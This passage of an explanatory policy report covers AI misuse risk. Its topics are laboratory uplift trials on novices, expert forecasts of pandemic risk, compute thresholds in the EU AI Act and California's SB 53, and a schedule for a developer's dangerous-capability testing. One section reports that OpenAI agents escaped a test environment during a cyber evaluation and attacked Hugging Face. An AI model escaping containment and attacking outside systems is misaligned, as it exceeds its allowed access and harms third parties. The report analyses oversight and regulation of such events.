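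This forecast was only about a test score, so wrong assumptions about attackers or laboratories can't explain the error. But the participants relied on their own judgment rather than a scaling law, so the result doesn't show whether a forecast based on compute would have been more accurate.

Experts in the study also estimated the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3%. According to a memo by the Forecasting Research Institute, this rose to 1.5% if a test in the first quarter of 2026 showed AI matching the top virology team. The experts gave both estimates before they knew about o3's result, so the increase is their prediction of how they would react to such news.

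A later survey suggests that the news may have mattered less than they predicted. Several months after o3 matched the top team, the institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Respondents' median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%. The two surveys had different participants, and the second also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, so this is not a clean before-and-after comparison. The middle half of individual estimates also spanned a factor of 200, from 0.005% to 1%.

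### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that measured uplift among 153 people with little laboratory experience. All of them had internet access. The researchers also gave 77 of them leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, and blocked AI tools for the other 76.

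Between June and August 2025, participants could spend 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. They had to find out how to do each task and choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The core sequence was to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus, which together model making a virus from its genetic sequence.

Four of the 77 participants with models (5.2%) completed the sequence, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to models more than doubling it. The interval is wide because only nine people finished. Two more successes in the group with models would have raised the ratio to 1.18.

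The researchers had expected many more people to finish. With the success rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. They therefore ran a further analysis that pooled the three core tasks with two others, pipetting and measuring RNA. From this they estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of people would succeed without a model, about 28% would succeed with one, with an interval of 15% to 52%. This makes a very large benefit unlikely for these models and users, but does not establish whether there was any benefit.

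Models appeared to help with parts of the work. Participants with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In cell culture, 68.8% of participants with a model succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and those with models finished about six days earlier. As with the 20-step network attack, real gains on individual steps can fail to increase the number of people who complete all of them.

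Parry and colleagues had asked their 77 forecasters to predict the main result before it was known.

| Forecast of the share completing the core sequence | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Assumption used to plan the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

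The virologists, who knew the most about the work, overestimated the novices most. Superforecasters came closest, though they still expected models to double the success rate. The ranking is uncertain because each group had so few people.

When 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also predicted that 7% of novices with models would complete the sequence if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in a repeat in 2030.

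### Why the test scores and the laboratory disagree

Models help novices much more with work they can do at a desk. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compares novices who had models with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models often did even better on their own, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

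AISI found a similar benefit for written plans. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. A ratio of odds sounds larger than the change in success rates. If 10% of people succeeded with only the internet, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 34% succeeded with a model. Writing a protocol is also only the first part of recovering a virus.

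One explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells. But a reanalysis of the trial by SecureBio and the research institute RAND suggests that poor advice also contributed. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined a step in the DNA assembly task that requires no manual skill, choosing which pieces to join and how.

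The original records suggested that 56 of the 60 participants with models who ordered materials had ordered the right pieces, but many had also ordered wrong ones. The laboratory notebooks showed that only 33 had used the right pieces in their last attempt, and only 29 of those had also used a suitable method. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded.

If all 60 had made the right choices and then succeeded at the same rate as those who did choose correctly, about 25 would have completed the task, twice the actual number. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at the laboratory work. It still shows that the trial did not measure manual skill alone.

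Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. This makes greater uplift plausible, but giving correct advice is still a test result, and only a new trial would show how many more novices succeed with these models' help. No one seems to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models. The METR post explains why such evidence arrives late. The 2025 trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and developers released four new leading models during it.

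SecureBio researchers also dispute how much protection inexperience provides. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to run a whole protocol takes weeks to months, while diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills.

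The trial supports part of this argument. More than half of the participants who had only the internet succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. But 144 of the 153 participants failed to complete the core sequence in eight weeks. Inexperience was a serious obstacle over that period, though a determined attacker could practice for longer.

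Better tests could narrow the gap between scores and laboratory results. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks that require a model to interpret raw experimental data. Existing tests often use images selected for scientific papers, which may be clearer than what people see in a laboratory. But a test can stop distinguishing between models. On SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, where a score of 31% exceeds that of the median expert, the five best models in the *Beam Model Technical Report* scored within one percentage point of one another. A developer could not tell from these scores which of the five would help an attacker most.

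### How Anthropic judges its own models

Developers have to decide on safeguards before a laboratory trial can show whether a model raises misuse risk, so they rely heavily on trials in which people write plans. Early planning trials found little benefit from using a model. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes a RAND study in which 45 participants worked in groups on plans for a biological attack. Groups with a language model did not score significantly higher than those with only the internet.

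Anthropic's results changed between 2024 and 2025. Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026), a Brazilian news report on a company statement, says a 2024 experiment with basic laboratory procedures found no evidence that Claude improved people's performance. In a later trial, participants had up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for obtaining biological weapons. Those using Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored higher than those with only the internet and made fewer errors that expert graders considered important.

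Anthropic then applied stricter protections to Opus 4, including automatic systems that check requests and answers. It did so because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons. This precautionary standard did not require Anthropic to show that an attack would succeed. The company acknowledges that the trial left out the practical skill, access to materials and persistence that a real attempt would require.

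Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. It judges that its leading models reach CB-1. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that neither model had crossed CB-2, although it expected Mythos 5 without safeguards to help well-resourced attackers significantly.

Part of the evidence for these judgments is again written work. In trials for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with PhDs earned 64% of the available points with a model's help and 37% with only the internet, but the graders did not consider even the best plans fully viable. Anthropic has to decide whether the large improvement in scores or the lack of a fully viable plan matters more for a given threshold, and it can't do so from the scores alone.

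### What else determines the risk

A rough calculation shows how much of the risk lies outside the model:

annual risk = attempts per year × chance of obtaining materials × chance that the laboratory work succeeds × chance of not being stopped

Suppose someone makes an attempt once every five years, with a 50% chance of obtaining the materials, a 10% chance of succeeding in the laboratory and a 30% chance of not being stopped. These invented numbers give an annual risk of 0.3%. If a model doubles the chance of laboratory success, the risk rises to 0.6%. If the model also encourages twice as many people to try, it rises to 1.2%. But if suppliers screen their customers and the chance of obtaining materials falls from 50% to 10%, the risk falls to 0.24% with the same model and the same number of attempts. The developer in the running example could predict its planned model's virology score perfectly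 and still not know most of these numbers, because none of them is in the training plan.

GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a more careful model of this kind, based on historical cases and expert judgment. It estimates that if AI enabled an additional 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and a study showed that it also significantly helped with attack planning, the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. Six subject experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave similar median estimates, but GovAI stresses that all the forecasts were highly uncertain.

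Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters how the risk of a major outbreak would change if a new trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without. The median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would only about double the overall risk. GovAI's estimate rises sixfold, but from a lower figure that covers only lone attackers. In percentage points, the two increases are close, at 0.5 for GovAI and 0.4 for Parry and colleagues. Neither estimate can be checked against actual attacks, because they are rare.

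Safeguards change the estimates about as much as capabilities do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's first study, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% with strong protection against bypassing a model's safeguards and a law requiring synthetic DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. In November 2026, Homeland Security News Wire linked to a *Science* report that the US had imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA. If such rules work, they lower the risk from models already released.

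How much a model raises misuse risk also depends on what the attacker already has. CSIS describes skills, money, equipment and materials as rungs of a ladder. A model that supplies missing knowledge may be of little use to someone without a laboratory, but enough for a team that lacks only that knowledge. Último Segundo reports that in 2026 Anthropic stopped several attempts by scientists to use its models for research that could have contributed to biological weapons. The Greek news site Enikos, summarizing a New York Times analysis, says that some of the requests appeared to come from state laboratories. The trial with novices provides little information about such users.

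It therefore does not refute *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which disputed claims that the models of the time posed minimal risk. In the same New York Times analysis, Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, takes the more reassuring view that chatbots have had a relatively limited effect on present risk, though he thinks this could change as models designed for biology improve.

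Experts may also benefit differently from novices. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents can help skilled users test far more biological designs than before. In one experiment published in August 2026, researchers used specialized genome models to design thousands of viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. CSIS points out that the experiment required expert staff, specially adapted models and extensive laboratory screening, so it is weak evidence of what a novice could do. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* notes that a relatively small model can do this design work after fine-tuning on biological data, so a developer or regulator looking only for large amounts of compute could miss it.

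Access to the model can change the risk even when its abilities stay the same. A developer that keeps the parameters confidential can block dangerous requests, suspend users and tighten its filters if the next laboratory trial shows substantial uplift. It loses these options once it publishes the parameters.

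## Deciding which models to test and regulate when the forecast is weak

Developers can't run a laboratory trial on every model they train, and regulators can't inspect every released model, so both need a simple way to decide which models to examine and when. They have often relied on training compute, which predicts particular skills poorly but is one of the few facts a developer knows about a model before it exists.

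### When a developer should test again

Early safety policies at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for repeating tests for dangerous capabilities each time effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) grew by a fixed factor. This rule is easy to apply during a training run because the developer always knows how much compute it has used.

Whether the rule catches a skill in time depends on where the tests happen to fall. In the running example, the developer regards a score of 64% on its software-security problems as dangerous. It last tested at 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, where its current model solved 55%, and the planned run ends at 1.2 × 10²⁵. If the score follows the fitted curve during the run, it will pass 64% at about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under halfway through. (A half-trained large model is not quite equivalent to a fully trained smaller one, so the figure is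 approximate.)

| Growth that triggers a test | Tests during the run, in FLOP | Forecast scores | First test above 64% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 2.4, 4.8 and 9.6 × 10²⁴ | 59%, 63%, 67% | At 9.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Fourfold | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 63% | None before the run ends |
| Sixfold | 7.2 × 10²⁴ | 65% | At 7.2 × 10²⁴ |

With a fourfold step, the developer tests shortly before the score becomes dangerous. The next test is due at 1.92 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which this run never reaches, so the developer would complete more than half of the training without learning that the score had become dangerous. The sixfold rule catches the change earlier than the twofold rule, but only by luck. A small step limits the worst case, since under a twofold rule compute can at most double between the moment a skill appears and the next test.

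Smooth improvement is also easier to predict. If a skill jumps between two snapshots, as some did in the Pythia experiments, a test just before the jump gives no warning.

Fine-tuning causes a different problem because it adds so little compute. To count its benefit as effective compute, the developer has to measure how much the model improved. Pretraining loss would be a poor measure, as the comparison of GPT-4o and o3 showed. Measuring the dangerous skill directly would work, but that is the test the rule was supposed to schedule.

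By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were basing major decisions about safeguards on descriptions of what a model can do, such as OpenAI's "Critical" level and Anthropic's CB-2 threshold. With these thresholds, a developer doesn't have to guess which ability a certain amount of compute will bring, but still has to decide when to test for it.

### Where the laws draw their lines

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe the first two rules to base legal duties on training compute. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. In the US, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to notify the government of training runs above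 10²⁶ operations, and to share their security measures and the results of tests in which people try to make the model misbehave. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, also sets its threshold at 10²⁶. As the National Law Review explains, every developer of a model above the threshold must publish a transparency report and report safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state their risk assessments.

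| Rule | Trigger | The planned model, at 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | Covered, 20% above the line |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Not covered, at about an eighth of the line |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Over 10²⁶ operations | Not covered |
| Line that US policy has used for biological models | Over 10²³ FLOP | Not covered, because it learns mainly from ordinary text |

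The lower threshold for biological models partly reflects what a model learns, unlike the other thresholds. Evo 2, the large genome model, was trained with about 22 times that amount of compute, but less than a quarter of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU and California do require developers to consider serious harms, and California's law mentions biological weapons. But knowing that a model reached 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP doesn't help a developer decide whether to test first for virology, network attacks or persuasion.

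Training the planned model on less data could change its legal status. If the developer used 5 trillion tokens instead of 6.32 trillion, compute would fall to about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU threshold. The re-estimated Chinchilla formula predicts the loss would rise by only about 0.004. The forecast score on the security problems would fall from 68% to 67%.

The counting method matters just as much near the threshold. Heim and Koessler note that there was no standard method for measuring training compute, and they recommend counting only pretraining. The EU law's explanatory text also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. If post-training added 14%, the most Heim and Koessler had seen in a large model, the developer's reduced plan would total 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP and exceed the threshold again.

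They give three reasons for leaving post-training out: scaling laws relate performance to pretraining compute, fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to that, and other companies may fine-tune the same model many times. The 1% figure is probably too low now, since developers have turned to reinforcement learning to train models to reason.

### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and "an even cruder proxy" for large-scale harm. But they argue that a regulator needs some way to find the models worth examining, and that compute has practical advantages over the alternatives. A developer can estimate it before training and calculate it easily afterwards. A company that rents out the chips can confirm the figure without seeing the model. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold spares developers with little money.

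They add that compute is hard to game, because a developer that uses less of it generally gets a weaker model. This argument is convincing for large reductions in compute but less so near a threshold, where the developer in the example could avoid the EU's duties with a loss of one percentage point.

They propose that compute should trigger notification, testing and risk assessment, and that the results should determine which safeguards the developer needs. A regulator could require some precautions from the start, provided the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary.

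Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, had argued earlier in 2024 that compute is a doubtful proxy for risk and that thresholds may soon become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that she pays too little attention to what thresholds are for. Much of the evidence since then supports Hooker about the proxy, including models whose capabilities didn't match their ranking by compute. But it doesn't refute their practical point, because a more accurate measure available only after training can't replace one available beforehand.

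Hooker's concern about obsolescence is easy to illustrate. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every year. A model as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in October 2023, when the US order set that line, would need only an eighth as much by October 2026:

10²⁶ / 2³ = 1.25 × 10²⁵

That is almost exactly what the developer's planned model will use. If the halving takes six months, the figure drops to 1.6 × 10²⁴, close to what the current model used. A regulator that wanted to keep catching models with the same level of general ability would have to lower the threshold every year.

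Heim and Koessler acknowledge this but also give reasons to raise the threshold. Experience may show that models just above it are harmless, and as costs fall, more small developers will cross it. Knowing how fast methods improve is therefore not enough to decide whether to raise or lower it.

Experts advising California reached a similar view of compute. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill, objecting that it targeted large models regardless of their risk and ignored smaller dangerous ones. The veto led to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which these experts wrote. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025) reports that they agreed size alone should not determine which models to regulate, and named risk evaluations and a model's "downstream footprint" as other factors.

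SB 53 adopted little of this. According to a California Assembly bill analysis, legislators explicitly excluded models below the compute threshold to address opponents' concerns. For the same reason, they dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. The state's technology department now recommends changes to the Legislature each year, so changing the thresholds takes new legislation.

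Other governments have left the same question open. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that AI laws and voluntary codes largely agree on what developers should do but differ on which companies and models to cover. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of companies as a decision California still has to make while implementing SB 53.

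### One model missed and one covered needlessly

Suppose a startup takes an openly available model with 8 billion parameters that, like Qwen3-8B, was trained with 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The startup pays to use the developer's planned model to write 10 billion tokens of worked solutions to software-security problems, then trains the small model on them.

- Original training of the small model: 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP
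- Writing the solutions: 2 × (316 × 10⁹) × 10¹⁰ = 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP
- Training on them: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10¹⁰ = 4.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP

The total is about 1.71 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the small model now solves 64% of the problems, it has reached the developer's danger level with about a sixth of the EU's compute threshold and under 2% of California's. The EU's broader way of counting makes almost no difference. A regulator could add the teacher's training compute, which would bring the total above 10²⁵. But the total for any model trained on a larger model's answers would then have to include the larger model's training compute, which outsiders often don't know.

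Suppose another company trains a customer-service assistant with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. This takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as the developer's planned model. The company trains it on conversations, news and product manuals in many languages, and leaves out specialist biology and almost all code. When tested with search tools, the assistant does no better than chance on virology questions and solves 2% of the security problems. The EU law would still presume that it poses systemic risk.

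The tests would still be worth running, because nobody could be sure of the result without them. They should also cover persuasion, an ability that the company's choice of data probably would not remove. But if all the results are reassuring, expensive protection against the theft of this model would add little safety. Heim and Koessler's proposal to let precautions lapse after testing would help with this, but not with the startup's model, because no one would have told the regulator about it.

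### Why the Hugging Face attack fell outside California's law

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment during a cyber evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's new law did not require OpenAI to report it. The law's 10²⁶ FLOP threshold may be the reason, since Anthropic says that most of its own 2026 models used less compute than that, and OpenAI's might have too.

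The explanation seems to be SB 53's threshold for reporting incidents, which the state said the attack did not meet (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) explains that the threshold covers only incidents involving deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has come about. The law defines catastrophic risk in terms of 50 or more deaths, chemical or biological weapons, or over $1 billion in theft or damage. A break-in that injured nobody would not meet the reporting threshold however much compute the model had used, so lowering the compute threshold to 10²⁵ would not have made the attack reportable.

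A law based on compute can therefore miss a dangerous event in at least two ways. It may not cover the model, or it may cover the model but not what the model did. The second gap is easier to close, because a developer that has already discovered an incident can report it without a forecast.

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it after the attack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes, including a wider definition of reportable incidents. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18.

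A report described in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends that the state set minimum safety standards and that independent organizations test models throughout training, development and deployment. Developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident, according to CalMatters in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The podcast host Rob Wiblin adds in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that developers would have to report any loss of control, even if it hurt no one. That requirement would plausibly have covered the Hugging Face attack.

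Accounts of the plan differ on which companies it would cover. The governor's office refers to standards for "all AI companies", while Wiblin describes standards for every large frontier company. If Wiblin's description is right, the standards would still not cover the startup in the example.

Under the plan, Wiblin says, companies would also report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much goes to AI systems doing AI research, and the state could cap that share. The state would then be measuring the activity it wants to limit, rather than using compute as a proxy for a skill.

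None of this is law yet. Legislators return on December 7, and Wiblin notes that an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028. Qualified evaluators are also scarce, and they may find it hard to be strict because AI companies choose whether to work with them. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. The report suggests that state officials could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors to companies.

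### The dispute over 10²⁵ FLOP

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposes a lower compute threshold than California's, combined with a test of company size. New US rules would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. The rules would address four kinds of catastrophic risk, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would have developers test their models for a defined set of such risks, so compute and company size would determine which models are tested but not what they are tested for.

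David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in October to a bill in Congress that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him predicting that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On November 30, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued that the proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs is about a hundred times below the compute of leading models, and that large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

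His concern about the line is reasonable. At the rate Meta's chips sustained when training Llama 3.1, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours:

10²⁵ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) = 6.9 million

At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $14 million. Many startups could raise that much, and more will be able to fund such a run as chips improve. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $140 million.

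The size test in Anthropic's June proposal addresses much of this objection. A startup that spends $14 million on a training run and $50 million on research in total would be exempt, however much compute its model used. If the bill in Congress keeps that test, Sacks's prediction could come true only for companies that grow past one of the dollar limits. His case is much stronger if the bill drops or weakens the test. Even exempt companies might bear some of the cost indirectly, for example if their model suppliers raise prices.

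His figure of 10²⁷ FLOP for leading models is also open to question. It would fit the long-running growth rate that Heim and Koessler give, about fourfold a year, which would make the largest runs a hundred times larger in a little over three years. But if most of Anthropic's 2026 models really used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold at that level would miss most of a leading company's models, and a threshold of 10²⁷ would miss even more. Some of those models would exceed a threshold of 10²⁵ by less than a factor of ten.

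A company's revenue is an even weaker predictor than compute of whether its model can attack a network, so an exemption for small companies covers a startup with a distilled hacking model as well as one with a harmless chatbot. Neither side of the dispute emphasizes this drawback. Supporters of the exemption have to assume that small companies rarely produce the most dangerous models, or that other laws will deal with those that do. The first assumption is plausible for the most advanced skills at any given time, but it becomes less plausible a year or two later, when the same skills are cheaper to reproduce.

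### Selecting models with a classified cyber test

The US government has since issued an order with no compute threshold, Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several departments to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency then decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

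The scheme is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and the developer and the government can choose those partners together. The order explicitly rules out using these provisions to create a licensing requirement.

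Such a test could avoid both mistakes in the worked examples. It could select the startup's small model for its hacking skill and pass over the customer-service assistant, even though the assistant had seven times the compute. It might also reveal the gap in hacking skill between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which their general scores largely hid.

The approach has its own gaps. A startup that doesn't suspect its model is dangerous has little reason to submit it, and the order gives the government no other way to select models for testing. The process measures only cyber ability, so a model with exceptional virology skills and ordinary hacking skills would not qualify. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train their models to the test, but it also keeps them from predicting whether a planned model will be covered. The result will also depend on how much compute the testers allow, as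 it did on AISI's Zero Energy range.

The 30 days of access come before the first release to partners. A developer that keeps improving the model afterwards would need to return for another test, but the order sets no schedule for retesting.

### What each measure costs and misses

Heim and Koessler consider capability tests, effective compute and direct estimates of risk better indicators of danger than training compute, but too slow or difficult to use as a first filter. They also suggest counting a model's users, which would show how many people a failure could affect, but that number is unknown before release.

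| Measure | When it is known | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, from the plan | Almost nothing | Data content, post-training, tools, small specialized models |
| Company revenue or research spending | Before training, from the accounts | Almost nothing | Dangerous models from small companies |
| Effective compute | Partly before training | Comparison tests for each new method | Skills that improve faster than general ability |
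| Capability tests | During or after training | Hundreds of dollars per long cyber attempt, plus months to build the test | Skills nobody thought to test, or that testers failed to draw out |
| Laboratory uplift trials | Months after a model exists | $1.9 million and over a year for the 2025 trial | Expert attackers, newer models |
| Number of users | After release | Little, if the developer shares it | Private misuse, copies of published models |

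Running a test costs far less than training a model. Ten attempts at AISI's hardest range would cost about $4,300 at the median cost of GPT-6 Astra's runs, while a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs millions. Most of the expense of testing comes from building good tests and finding people who can run and interpret them. A regulator could therefore afford to run an existing test on many models below its compute threshold, but not to develop a new test for each.

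A regulator could use a compute threshold to require developers to register large training runs before they begin. Short standard tests for each dangerous skill would then show which of those models need closer study. The regulator would run the same tests on some models below the threshold, especially those distilled from a model above it or trained on specialist data. Incident reports would help identify models that both the threshold and the tests missed.

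### Using compute for timing and tests for content

A developer can divide the work similarly, using compute to decide when to test and its threat profiles to decide what the tests should measure. For the planned model, the procedure could run as follows.

1. **Set a level for each skill before training.** The developer lists the skills that matter in its threat profiles and the score at which each becomes dangerous. For software security, this is 64%. With the safety buffer, the level for action is 55%, which the current model has already reached, so the stronger protections must be in place before the new run starts.

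2. **Estimate the earliest point at which each skill could become dangerous.** The central forecast puts the security score at 64% after 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But if the current model's true score is 57% instead of 55%, the same calculation gives 3.6 × 10²⁴, or 30% of the way through the run. If its true score is 53%, the crossing comes at 1.1 × 10²⁵, more than 90% of the way through. An error of two points in one measurement can therefore move the date across most of the run. The developer should plan for the early end and begin testing before 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

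3. **Test more often where the forecast is uncertain.** From 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, increases of 25% would give seven tests before the end of the run, at 3, 3.8, 4.7, 5.9, 7.3, 9.2 and 11.4 × 10²⁴. Each can begin with inexpensive checks, such as partial credit on long tasks, the probability of correct answers and the loss on specialist text. If any of them approaches its warning level or jumps unexpectedly, the developer runs the full test.

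4. **Give the full test realistic help.** The testers should fine-tune a copy of the model for the task, connect it to the tools an attacker would have, and allow as many tokens as a determined user could afford. A weak result without this help reveals little about misuse.

5. **Test again after changes that add little compute.** New reasoning training, a new tool or better agent software should trigger a test even if total compute rises by less than 1%. So should a fixed date, perhaps every three months while the model is in use, because outsiders may discover techniques that the developer doesn't know about.

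6. **Compare every result with its forecast.** If the security score reaches 64% at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 5.8 × 10²⁴, the developer should bring forward the remaining tests and widen its margins for the next model. It should keep separate records for each skill, since a good forecast for cyber says little about virology.

7. **Finish the most demanding tests before publishing the parameters.** The developer can't withdraw the copies afterwards, so an uncertain result is a reason to wait.
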